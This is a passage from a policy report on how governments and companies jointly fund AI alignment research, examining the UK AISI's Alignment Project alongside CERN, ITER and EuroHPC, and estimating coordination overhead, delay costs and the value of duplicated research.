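Amounts are public for only three contributions, which are OpenAI's, Canada's and Amazon's credits. OpenAI's is the largest. Canada's was up to C$1 million, or about 3% of the fund, which BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* valued at C$29 million at its launch. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also providing computing resources, but gave no amount.

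| Partner | Contribution | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Grants, and staff to run the programme and advise researchers | None |
| Canada's institute, through CIFAR | Grants to Canadian projects | Up to C$1 million |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Not specified | None |
| UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Not specified | None |
| OpenAI | Money for grants | £5.6 million |
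| Amazon Web Services | Computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Computing resources | None |
| Microsoft | Funding, with no details | None |
| Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures | Probably investment in companies | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Help in administering OpenAI's grant | None |
| Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not specified | None |

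The most important missing figure is AISI's own contribution. Without it, nobody outside the coalition can tell how much of the fund would have remained if the British government had withdrawn.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers at universities, non-profits or companies anywhere in the world could apply. They first submitted a short expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. The deadline was 10 September 2025, six weeks after the launch, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist a week later.

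More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI researchers acting as "research sponsors" judged them on five criteria:

- whether the proposal was relevant to alignment
- whether the team could carry it out with the time and money requested
- whether the idea was new
- whether the results would be of practical use
- whether the team had the necessary skills and record.

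A project had to pass all five. AISI shortlisted 101, about one in eight. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its proposal and budget with a sponsor's help. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't favour projects they had helped to write.

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that the independent panel would make recommendations and a "Selection Board Panel" would decide. It doesn't name the board's members or say whether the partners had seats on it. AISI mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board in its account of the completed round, but doesn't name them either.

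The project also has seven outside advisers. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) say the advisers will guide its direction and research focus. One of them, Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant. Conflicts of interest were supposed to be considered throughout the assessment, but AISI hasn't published how it handled this one or whether the advisers helped choose projects.

The 60 awards went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants won nothing. The awards could hardly have been so concentrated if many of those countries had been paying into a fund that guaranteed each participating country a minimum return. Only three governments were known to be contributing, so AISI didn't face that constraint.

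Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and lasted one year by default. The coalition pays them monthly in arrears as teams report on their progress, although it can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Paying in arrears protects the funders if a project fails, but a small non-profit may have to cover a month's salaries before it receives anything.

### Whether the partners merged their money

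The published rules suggest that the partners didn't pool all their money. Governments and companies could join by offering their own grants, computing or investment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How to apply* said that each funder could score proposals by its own criteria, and that funders other than AISI could set different grant terms. Only some funders would consider companies. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the programme as a whole.

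Canada's contribution was tied to its own researchers from the start. Davidson described it as money "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". But Canadian projects could also get money from other backers. LawZero, which is based in Montreal, isn't one of the four projects Canada paid for, so its grant must have come from another backer. A virtual common pot would not have allowed this.

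OpenAI's contribution was less restricted. The company announced it after the experts had reviewed the proposals, and said the money didn't influence the selection but allowed more of the approved projects to go ahead. At the average of £450,000 per project, it would have covered about 12. OpenAI's account is plausible given the timing, though a company that pays for a fifth of one round may have some influence over the priorities of the next.

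Money probably crossed borders as well. Several of the winners, including Bergemann and Silverstein, work at American universities. The US government isn't a partner, so either the British government paid for some of this research or private donors did. AISI hasn't published which funder paid for which project.

The Alignment Project is therefore in effect a group of funders that share an application form and most of the reviewing, with some money that can go anywhere and some that can't. Its partners commit to less than Weave funders, who promise in advance to accept the lead agency's decision. A funder in the Alignment Project may apply its own criteria and pick the projects it wants. This probably made it easier to recruit 15 partners with different aims. ARIA, for example, was particularly interested in mathematical guarantees for AI systems, which its own programme also funds.

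A good proposal could still fail if no backer wanted to fund it, much as a good Eurostars project could fail when a country ran out of money. Nobody outside the coalition knows how often this happened, because AISI hasn't released the panel's ranking or the funders' separate scores.

### Who owns the results

Researchers own whatever they develop with a grant, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide and permanent licence to use it, which it can pass on to others. This would presumably let AISI share a new training method with the Canadian and Australian institutes without negotiating with each university. But the licence goes to "the Alignment Project", a coalition that includes competing AI companies, and the guidance does not specify which members could use it.

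Publication terms depend on who funds the project. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that they would decide any publication restrictions case by case, and that projects with private investment might have to consider commercially sensitive information. A company would also receive its money in exchange for shares rather than as a grant. Such a company may produce useful safety tools, but other countries benefit less from research they can't read, which weakens the case for governments to support it as a public good.

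### Canada as a smaller partner

Canada joined the Alignment Project while building its own programme through CIFAR, which received C$27 million from the government. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's directors originally planned to begin with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival.

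The programme's first awards were ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The four alignment projects brought its total to 16, so alignment in the narrow sense makes up a quarter of the programme's projects but less than 4% of its C$27 million.

Those four are closely related to the central problems of alignment. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto uses game theory to look for guarantees about how several AI agents behave when they work together. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a system that has started to misbehave after release. His colleague Bei Jiang is adapting statistical methods for rare events to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. Yonatan Kahn, also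 in Toronto, simulates particle-physics data with known underlying rules, so researchers can check whether a model has learned them.

Each project gets C$165,000 for the first year, roughly £90,000, which is a fifth of the Alignment Project's average grant. Funding for a second year is possible. The first year costs C$660,000 across the four projects, so the original C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of them. Brooks reports that the researchers also get computing resources and expert support, so the total support is worth more than the cash alone.

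This looks like a good deal for Canada. It got access to an international competition and to AISI's specialists for less than the cost of two average grants, and its money stayed in Canada. The coalition gained less from Canada's money than from having a second government involved. But if every partner contributed on these terms, little money would be left for the best proposals from countries that don't contribute.

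### Fast, but dependent on AISI

The first round was quick by the standards of international funding. It took less than seven months from the launch to the announcement of the winners. ESA's launcher competition took 17 months from the call for proposals to the first contracts, and HERA's first call took 20 months to the last contracts. The comparison slightly overstates the Alignment Project's speed, because an announcement comes before some of the paperwork. AISI also missed its target of notifying applicants by 19 November 2025, and Irving was still looking for money eight days later.

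AISI could move fast because it already had a grants portal, a standard contract and researchers who could judge the proposals. It didn't need to negotiate a joint budget before opening the call, and new donors could join after most of the reviewing was finished. These are large advantages over most of the European networks.

But joining the fund also meant accepting AISI's rules. Under a law written for British purposes, a company could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain British subsidies over three years. AISI also chose the research priorities, which concern AI systems that might take actions dangerous to "our collective security". Those priorities suit a security institute better than they might suit a partner worried about, say, unfair treatment by ordinary chatbots.

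The dependence became more obvious in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to open a second round that summer, and in March it repeated this in *Our priority research areas*. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason for the missing second round. One possible explanation is that it had lost many of the people who ran the first. Irving and two other founders of Resolution came from AISI's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers joined them. Resolution says in its announcement that this team ran the Alignment Project, but doesn't connect the departures with the missing round. Another possible explanation is money, since AISI's budget was due to fall slightly in 2026/27. The government's extra funding came only in October, after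 AISI had changed its plans. It could pay for another round in 2027 if ministers and AISI's remaining staff want one.

Resolution isn't a direct replacement because it will mainly do its own research, with a large office in Berkeley, and says only that it may give grants to others in future. A mathematician in one of the 34 countries that won nothing could previously apply to AISI, but may now have to wait for an academic grant programme whose rules are unknown.

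It is too early to judge the 60 projects by their results. Most were due to last about a year, so many will finish in 2027. AISI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the round. The coalition had 16 backers, including AISI, but none of the other 15 opened a second round when AISI stopped taking applications.

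## Jointly owned laboratories and facilities

A jointly owned laboratory depends less on any one government than the Alignment Project does on Britain's. It has its own staff and budget, and a member that wants to leave must give notice and keep paying until it leaves. But founding such a laboratory usually takes a treaty, and a badly designed treaty may bind its members for decades.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example of a successful jointly owned laboratory. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is many years late and far over budget. The table compares their rules, which come mostly from CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) and the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European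 Union.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Mostly cash, in proportion to national income | Mostly components |
| Votes | One per country | Weighted by contribution |
| Budget | Two-thirds of the countries voting | Unanimity for the total, a weighted vote for each year if consensus fails |
| Choice of director-general | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity |
| Staff | No national shares in the treaty | Qualifications, but with posts spread in relation to contributions |
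| Buying equipment | The laboratory | Each member's own agency |
| Leaving | Allowed since the treaty's seventh year, with at least a year's contributions still to pay | Allowed since the tenth year, except for the host; a leaver still owes its share of construction |

### CERN, with one budget and one director

According to CERN, its 25 member states owe it CHF 1.23 billion for 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of that and Estonia 0.17%, but each has one vote on CERN's Council. If every member voted, the 17 smallest contributors, which together pay 23%, could pass a budget against the other eight. They presumably don't try this because the large members could leave. The Council can also cap any country's share.

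Because the shares follow national income, members don't have to renegotiate them for each new machine. The Convention also discourages countries from waiting for others to pay. A country that joins late owes a special contribution towards equipment already bought, which reduces what the other members owe. In the earlier two-country example, B did best by letting A fund the research. Under CERN's rule, B would have to pay towards past spending if it joined later, although its scientists could still read the published results for free without joining.

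CERN spends its members' money itself, and countries whose firms win little of it complain. It calculates a return coefficient over four years, much as ESA does, but guarantees no member a minimum. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* lists 11 member states with a coefficient of at least 1 for supplies, and two, Norway and Israel, below 0.4. ESA's rules would require a plan to correct both. Germany and the UK, CERN's largest contributors, remain members even though both have coefficients below 1, according to CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*.

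When a country has a low return, CERN can let one of its firms match the lowest bid and take the contract. CERN can also restrict a tender to firms from the 12 countries with the lowest coefficients, if it expects enough competition among them. An older version of this second rule covered only countries with coefficients below 0.4. In *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, Lara, who heads procurement at CERN, described a "yo-yo effect" in which CERN could no longer invite a country's firms once that country rose above the line. Lara also warned that as fewer countries qualified, competition would fall and prices might rise. CERN (2024) proposed the list of 12 instead.

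The coefficient for supplies covered only about 22% of the budget in 2023, according to CERN. Local suppliers dominate building work, services and utilities, so the host countries, France and Switzerland, gain more than the coefficient indicates. Other members probably tolerate this because they mainly want their physicists to use the machines.

### ITER, with components instead of cash

ITER's seven members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. Each wanted its own firms to do some of the work so that it could learn how to build fusion reactors, which could become a valuable industry. They therefore agreed to make most of their contributions in kind.

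1. The members divide the reactor's components among themselves, according to their interests and industrial capacity.
2. They give each component an agreed value in a virtual currency.
3. Each member's "domestic agency" hires firms to make its components.
4. The agency delivers them to France, where the central ITER Organization assembles the reactor.

The EU pays about 45% of the cost of building the ITER fusion reactor, and the other members pay about 9% each, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025).

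Building ITER spread know-how among its members. Six countries learned to make superconducting cable for the magnets, for example, although one or two factories might have made it more cheaply. The treaty also requires members to license anything they invent for ITER to the others, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research.

But nobody controlled the whole machine, and the central organisation had to assemble it from parts ordered by agencies it couldn't command. Under an earlier plan, Europe would make seven of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, which holds the fusion reaction, and South Korea would make the other two. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* reports that the two contractors used different techniques and tolerances and duplicated tests. Changing one component meant changing others, so every modification led to negotiations between the central organisation,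 the members and their suppliers.

The ITER treaty requires an outside review of the project's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, led the 2013 review. ITER's governing Council allowed only a small group to read the full report, but the *New Yorker* published its summary. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes a warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Madia's team called the leadership weak and criticised the lack of a reliable schedule. According to the journal Science (2014), the team also found that the Council acted only on unanimous decisions, with a "devastating effect" on cost and schedule. The treaty requires unanimity only for certain major decisions, so the Council was partly responsible for this problem.

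Domestic agencies sometimes bypassed the central managers and put pressure on them through their countries' Council delegates. The management was also top-heavy, partly because staff nationalities had to reflect each country's share of the funding. Osamu Motojima, then director-general, complained that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people. Robert Iotti, who chaired the Council, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but didn't always resist political pressure.

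Motojima became ITER's director-general through a bargain over nationality. After Japan lost the contest to host ITER, the members let it name the first two directors-general. The EU also promised Japan extra staff posts and part of the EU's own manufacturing work, worth about 10% of construction costs, according to the European Commission.

Madia and his two colleagues were all American, and some US senators wanted to stop paying for ITER, so ITER's other members might have suspected a political motive. But an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011.

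### What the reforms changed

In February 2014 the ITER Council accepted every recommendation, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* reported that Motojima had begun to centralise construction management and planned to close three of the nine directorates. In March 2015 the Council appointed a French director-general, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed a new action plan (Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*). But the members still deliver components through their own agencies, and all seven would have to ratify any amendment to the treaty.

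ITER's members originally expected to finish construction in 2016. A new plan in 2024 delayed the end of assembly by ten years, to 2035, and the end of the project by 17 years, to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. Auditors warned in October 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. The total for all seven members is less clear because each calculates the cost of its components in its own currency.

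Poor governance can't explain all of the latest delay, which Nuclear Engineering International attributes partly to defective components, inflation, supply problems and a switch from beryllium to tungsten for the reactor's inner wall. Assembly has recently gone better. The sixth of nine vessel modules was installed almost six months ahead of the new schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in November 2026, and the last two should be in place by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). The reforms may have helped, but the new schedule is also easier to beat because it allows ten extra years.

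### How much the rules explain

Two cases can't establish that cash and majority votes work and that components and unanimity don't, especially when the cases differ in so many other ways.

ITER might have struggled even with CERN's treaty. Its members include geopolitical rivals, whereas CERN's founders were European neighbours. CERN began with two accelerators, one of them a fairly modest machine of a type physicists had already built elsewhere, and moved on to larger ones over decades. ITER's members had to create an organisation, a design and a working culture all at once, for a reactor with no precedent. They also expected fusion to become an industry, which gave them more reason to fight over contracts than particle physicists had.

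Contributions from partners don't always cause trouble. The international collaborations that run CERN's large experiments pay for most of the detector parts that CERN buys, and the laboratory hasn't had ITER's problems. This may be because CERN's accelerator can run even if a detector is late, whereas ITER can't close its vacuum vessel until every sector has arrived.

The evidence from inside ITER is more convincing than the comparison with CERN, because reviewers and managers saw the split authority cause particular disputes and delays. But they could trace only a small part of the overrun to it. By 2014 the estimated total cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, a rise of more than €10 billion. Repeatedly renegotiating designs had cost "tens of millions of euros", less than 1% of that rise. The full cost of split authority must be higher, because each dispute also delayed thousands of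 people who were still drawing salaries, but nobody appears to have separated the cost of these delays from the cost of delays caused by difficult engineering.

It is also unclear whether the members would have agreed to anything better. "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," Iotti told Science. The US or Japan might have refused to send billions in cash to a laboratory in France, just as some of ESA's members might pay less without juste retour.

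### EuroHPC, where members own shares of computing time

EuroHPC is an EU body that buys and runs supercomputers with groups of European countries. Its board consists of the European Commission, 35 countries and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). Its machines are in several countries, including Finland, Italy, Spain and Slovenia. Researchers can use them remotely, so there is little need for a single site.

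For each machine, EuroHPC chooses a host, and one or more countries agree to share the cost with the EU. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, and the participating countries divide the rest. Suppose a supercomputer costs €200 million to buy and run over its lifetime, and the EU pays €100 million, the host country €60 million, and two partner countries €30 million and €10 million. The EU gets 50% of the time. If the three countries divide the other half in proportion to their payments, they get 30%, 15% and 5%.

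The EU's half of the computing time goes to projects from across the participating countries, including those that paid nothing towards this machine, while each country can reserve its hours for its own researchers. This is a mixed pot that distributes computing time instead of grants. It also avoids a difficulty with juste retour in a small fund, because computing time is easier than a grant to divide in proportion to each country's contribution.

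EuroHPC has been less successful at attracting private money. By the end of 2024 it had received about €2.7 million, or 0.3%, of the €900 million it expected from private members between 2021 and 2027, according to Science|Business. Auditors attribute shortfalls like this partly to the slow start of the EU's programmes, but an alignment fund that relied on companies to pay for computing would be taking a similar risk.

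The EU has changed the arrangement for its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. According to EuroHPC JU, a member state promises to finance its share of any gigafactory on its own territory. Other members must at least match any extra EU money (EUR-Lex). A paper from the Council of the EU describes EuroHPC and national authorities buying computing time together, so governments can share a large computer without owning it.

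### What alignment research needs from a shared site

Particle physicists share CERN because its accelerators are too expensive for most countries to build alone. Much alignment research needs no such equipment. Bergemann and Morris can apply mechanism design to AI from their own universities, and Jin's work on game theory needs time and good colleagues more than equipment. Small experiments on open models need some computing, but a grant can pay for that. A joint laboratory would not help with this kind of work, and researchers would have to move to another country to join it.

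A large experiment, such as testing a new training method on a big model, may cost more than one institute can afford. Pooled money could buy enough computing for a few such tests a year. But researchers can work remotely, as they do with EuroHPC's supercomputers, and the Alignment Project already offers credits on Amazon's cloud. Joint ownership also looks less attractive for AI chips than for particle accelerators. CERN still uses the proton synchrotron that its founders planned in the 1950s, while a cluster of AI chips is out of date within a few years. The best reason to own the chips would be security, or independence from the companies under study.

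Security is also the strongest reason for a shared building. Some alignment experiments need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a developer that shares them risks having them stolen. It might refuse to send them to ten institutes but agree to put them in one well-guarded facility, where visiting researchers could run experiments and leave with only their results. Members would then need only one security system and one agreement with each developer. Even with such a facility, a developer would still have to agree to provide its weights, unless a government forced it to.

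CERN's treaty would be a poor model for a jointly owned alignment laboratory. It requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, which could be dangerous if an experiment revealed how to remove a model's safeguards. The treaty also allows members to expel a country that fails to meet its obligations. ITER's treaty has no article on expulsion, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Russia has kept a role in the project despite EU sanctions. A laboratory that held unreleased AI models would need a quick way to exclude a member, and would probably need to start with few members.

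A joint laboratory could also employ enough specialists that they learn from each other and the work continues when a few leave. AISI's alignment team was so small that losing its leaders to Resolution may have ended a grant programme. But a new laboratory would recruit from the same small group as the national institutes, which would lose staff who advise their own ministers. Resolution is also building a large team without a treaty. If governments do found a laboratory, ITER's experience is a good reason not to reserve posts by nationality, since the best candidates may come from only a few countries.

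A jointly owned laboratory would also take time to set up. European governments met to discuss a nuclear research laboratory in December 1951, and CERN's Convention came into force in September 1954. That was fast for a treaty, but the AI models that alignment researchers study can change completely in less time. CERN's founders started work before ratification, using a temporary agreement in February 1952 to set up a council to plan the laboratory. Governments that wanted a secure site for alignment research could also start before a treaty was in force, by paying to expand an existing institute and dividing the computing time by contract, as EuroHPC's members do.

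## What coordination costs to run

Even if governments avoid a treaty by expanding an existing institute, someone has to run the arrangement. A secretariat publishes the calls, organises the reviews and collects the reports. Each national agency spends staff time negotiating with the others and checking its own applicants. Researchers write proposals, most of which fail. Overhead compares the cost of all this work with the money that reaches projects:

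overhead = (secretariat + agencies' staff time + applicants' time) ÷ money awarded

Suppose a fund awards €20 million. Its secretariat costs €600,000, ten agencies each spend €60,000 on staff time, and the applicants' time is worth €1.8 million. The overhead totals €3 million, or 15% of the amount awarded. The fund's own accounts would show only the secretariat's €600,000, or 3%.

Delay is a fourth cost. It can be financial, as it was at ITER, where split management kept people waiting while they drew full pay. In a grant programme, though, delay mainly makes the research less useful when it arrives, so it has to be judged separately.

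### Secretariats are the cheapest part

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Its annexes compile ten years of accounts from research partnerships that have their own legal body. Most of these partnerships spent little on running themselves. Running costs were 2.3% of their combined spending, ranging from 0.6% to 9.6% for individual partnerships. A separate group of innovation networks, which keep offices across Europe, spent about 12%. Total spending includes what the partners put into projects themselves, so running costs would be a larger share of the money awarded. The figures exclude EuroHPC, whose costs the Commission couldn't verify.

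The EU's administration takes about 4% of spending on Horizon Europe as a whole. The Commission surveyed more than 17,000 applicants and estimated that they spent time worth €34,000 to €50,000 for every €1 million committed to research. Together these give an overhead of about 8% or 9%. The estimate of applicants' costs for the previous programme was two to three times as high, but the Commission attributes the difference to better data rather than a real saving.

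Grant holders expect to spend a further 9% to 12% of their project costs on administration, such as financial reports, after winning a grant. The formula excludes this cost because the grants pay for it, but it is at least as large as the overhead.

### What a joint call adds

That figure includes almost none of national agencies' staff time, because they don't run Horizon Europe's main calls. In a joint call, their staff time can be substantial. Gøtke and colleagues sent a survey to about 450 partners in the first ERA-NET Cofund networks and held more than 70 interviews. Preparing the joint call and the network's other activities usually took three person-months or more. Coordinators spent a further three months or more on management, and up to three on the legal agreements.

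The average call had 16 countries and a budget of €21.6 million. If one agency in each country spent three person-months on preparation, and a year of staff time cost €80,000, the total would be €320,000, or 1.5% of the budget. That is a minimum, since the agencies also had to check applicants and monitor projects. The Commission's standard rate for coordination, which it based on the costs of earlier networks, gives a higher estimate. With indirect costs, the rate was €36,250 per partner per year. Sixteen partners over five years would cost €2.9 million, or 13% of the budget, but this would also pay for work such as training and strategy papers. The true cost of one call is probably between the two estimates.

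The cost of applicants' time may also be a larger share of the funding in joint calls, because the budgets are smaller. The Cofund call on water received 106 proposals and awarded €14.7 million. At the Commission's average of €21,000 to €32,000 per proposal, applying would have cost the equivalent of 15% to 23% of the money awarded. The real figure was probably lower, because the call had two stages and most teams wrote only a short outline.

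The financial rules took up time as well. Networks could use part of the EU's top-up to run the call only if their members put the same amount of extra national money into projects. Suppose the national funders provide €10 million and the EU €5 million. If the network takes €300,000 of the top-up for its secretariat, the national funders must provide €10.3 million, so that projects still receive €15 million.

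Officials called this the "black box". It suited agencies that found it easier to pay for research than for administration, but it meant keeping two budgets. The network also had to plan its administration without knowing how much EU money it would get, because it only found out once the call was over. Coordinators told Gøtke and colleagues that the model led to hours of discussion and was especially hard to explain to newcomers.

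Among coordinators, 28% thought the costs of taking part outweighed the benefits, and 44% thought the benefits were greater. Among the other partners, who did less of the work, 18% thought the costs were greater. Some networks were a heavier administrative burden than national programmes, yet the vast majority of national officials said their countries would keep participating at the current level. They valued contact with other agencies and access to foreign expertise, neither of which is included in the formula.

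More ambitious arrangements take longer to set up. European Joint Programmes, which combine joint calls with research and training by the partners themselves, needed about two years of preparation. According to ERA-LEARN's *EJP Cofund under H2020*, that was only possible where the partners already worked well together, and each programme needed a specialised coordination team. Article 185 of the EU treaty lets the EU join a programme that several member states run together. These partnerships, such as the first two phases of Eurostars, were more demanding still because the EU has to pass a law for each one.

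### From 120 partnerships to 49, and back up to 60

Partnerships that are each reasonable can together become hard to manage. When the EU's previous research programme ended in 2020, there were 120 partnerships of seven types, and an evaluation had found the system too complex. The Commission cut them to 49 partnerships of three types.

The number of partnerships then began to rise again. One older partnership got an extension, and plans for ten new ones brought the total to 60. Of these, 54 were active at the end of 2025, according to ERA-LEARN's *European Commission publishes Annual Report on RTD Activities*. National funders are at the core of 22 of the 60, according to ERA-LEARN's 45-page introduction for newcomers, *Guide on co-funded European Partnerships* (2026). ERA-LEARN's support is itself a cost of coordination, which the EU has paid since 2009. In the 2016 survey, 70% of respondents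 hadn't heard of ERA-LEARN.

The interim evaluation found that some subjects were better coordinated after the cut, but the communities from the old partnerships had not fully merged. Four partnerships complained that monitoring cost them too much. ERA-LEARN's *European Partnerships in the Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe* adds that partnerships with their own data systems caused long reporting delays. It is unclear whether the cut saved any money, because the Commission combined the running costs of old partnerships with those of their successors. The Commission has proposed an even smaller set for the next research programme, and partnerships would no longer continue automatically, according to ERA-LEARN's *partnership stakeholder forum 2025 proceedings*.

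Alignment research has only a handful of joint arrangements so far, but the European experience is a reason to give each new one an end date. A partnership's staff and grant holders have an interest in keeping it going, and it is easier to start a new partnership than to close an old one.

### What 800 applications cost

If each of the Alignment Project's roughly 800 applications took 15 to 30 working days, the teams would have spent 12,000 to 24,000 working days on them, or 200 to 400 for each of the 60 awards.

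Measured times suggest this is a fair assumption for a full proposal. In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists and found that a proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators 55, a total of about 21 working days. Medical research proposals take longer. *Can't We Do Better?*, a study of proposal writing, cites a survey by Herbert and colleagues of applicants to Australia's main medical research funder, who spent 38 days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmitted one.

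The Alignment Project first asked applicants for only a short form, and the 101 shortlisted teams then wrote full proposals. In the last row of the table, the assumed time is three days for the form and another 20 for the full proposal. The assumed value of a working day is £300 in every row.

| Time per application | Total days | Days per award | Cost | Share of the £27 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
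| 15 days | 12,000 | 200 | £3.6 million | 13% |
| 21 days, as for astronomers and psychologists | 16,800 | 280 | £5.0 million | 19% |
| 30 days | 24,000 | 400 | £7.2 million | 27% |
| 38 days, as for Australian medical researchers | 30,400 | 507 | £9.1 million | 34% |
| 3 days, plus 20 for shortlisted teams | 4,420 | 74 | £1.3 million | 5% |

On these assumptions, the short first stage saved at least 7,500 days of work. Some of the time applicants do spend isn't wasted, since a team can send a rejected proposal elsewhere. Von Hippel and von Hippel's respondents also reported modest benefits from writing proposals, apart from the money.

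Short applications don't guarantee low overhead, however. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme for health services research whose applicants spent about seven days on a proposal. In its first round, 74 eligible teams competed for A$275,000 and six won. The teams spent about 500 days in total, or one day for every A$550 awarded. A day of a researcher's time probably cost close to that, so the applications may have cost nearly as much as the scheme gave out. A small fund that attracts many applicants can waste more than it awards.

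### Why delay is worse in AI

Funders measure their speed in different ways, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| Funding | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | First conversation to confirmation | 6 weeks |
| Australian health services scheme | Submission to decision | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Alignment Project | Launch to announcement | Under 7 months |
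| Horizon Europe, average | Deadline to signed grant | 8 months |
| ERC grants for early-career researchers, 2022 | Deadline to signed grant | 13 months |
| ESA's launcher competition | Call to first contracts | 17 months |
| HERA's first call | Opening to last contracts | 20 months |

Horizon Europe's average of 240 days, up from 187 under the previous programme, leaves out the months in which officials write the call and applicants prepare their proposals. One grant holder, who applied in November for a project that began the following October, complained to the Commission that in that time "even the technologies can change a lot".

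Findings about AI models usually lose value with time. Developers release new models every few months, so a funding call that takes 18 months can outlast the models it was written for. Suppose a finding about how current models deceive their users stays useful for three years from the day the call is written, and the project takes a year. If the call takes seven months, the results arrive in month 19 and stay useful for 17 months. If it takes 18 months, they arrive in month 30 and stay useful for only six. The slower call loses 11 of those 17 useful months, or almost two-thirds, which is a far greater loss than any overhead in this section.

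Theory lasts longer. If a mathematical result stays useful for 20 years, the same 11-month delay takes up about 5% of that time. A fund could therefore use a slower procedure for theory than for experiments on particular models. It could also define its calls by problem rather than by model, so that teams can switch to a newer system without asking permission. But slow calls can still lose alignment researchers, who may take jobs at AI companies while waiting a year for a grant.

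The fastest alignment funding has come from a private donor, Coefficient Giving, which took six weeks to reach a decision about a single organisation. A public fund couldn't easily do the same, because it would normally have to hold an open competition and account for its choice. The Alignment Project is a fairer comparison because it held an open competition.

### What makes coordination cheaper

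Coordination gets easier with practice. Gøtke and colleagues found that newcomers to Cofund worried most about administrative work, a lack of staff and clashing national rules, while partners with more than six years' experience worried more about shrinking research budgets. Nineteen of the 27 networks had grown out of earlier ones or were linked to other joint programmes, so most could build on existing cooperation. Repeated calls let partners use what they have learned about the rules for more grants. A fund that stops after a single round, as the Alignment Project has done so far, loses part of that benefit.

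A standing secretariat keeps the experience of running calls in one place. ERAC points out that a few European agencies already run calls for many networks, so a new network can hire one of them instead of training its own staff. Common rules would also save applicants time. In ERAC's survey, 57% of funded researchers reported problems with double submission or double evaluation caused by different national procedures.

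Simpler payment rules can reduce administrative work after the award. Under Horizon Europe's lump-sum grants, the EU agrees a fixed price for each part of a project and pays it when the work is done, so grant holders don't have to submit detailed accounts. The Commission estimates that this saves each partner six to eight working days per reporting period, worth 1.4% to 1.8% of a typical grant. Some universities and research centres fear that the work will move to the proposal stage, where applicants have to justify their budgets in more detail. Among lump-sum grant holders who answered a survey, 45% reported no increase in the time it took to write a proposal and 17% reported a large increase.

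Not requiring teams to be international may save the most time. In the Commission's survey, the typical coordinator of a joint proposal spent about 40 days on it and each partner about 20. A team with partners in two other countries would therefore spend around 80 days, and one with ten partners around 240. Researchers who applied alone spent about 40 days. A three-country rule like NordForsk's would double the time spent applying for an alignment project that needs only one laboratory.

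## When duplicated research is waste and when it is useful

Some duplicated research is worth paying for, so a fund that eliminated all of it would do harm, even though governments often justify the cost of coordination by saying it should prevent duplication. There are four ways two teams can end up doing similar work.

1. Unknowing repetition: two funders pay for the same experiment because neither has heard of the other's.
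2. Deliberate replication: a second team repeats an experiment to check the result.
3. Parallel attempts: several teams attack the same problem with different methods.
4. Rebuilt tools: each team writes software that it could have copied.

Unknowingly repeating a study or rebuilding an existing tool is wasteful, although an accidental repeat at least confirms the original result if both teams publish. Replication can expose errors, as it did in the Network's pilot, and is worth funding when other people rely on the result. If ten alignment teams plan to build on a new training method, it makes sense to pay an eleventh to check that the method works.

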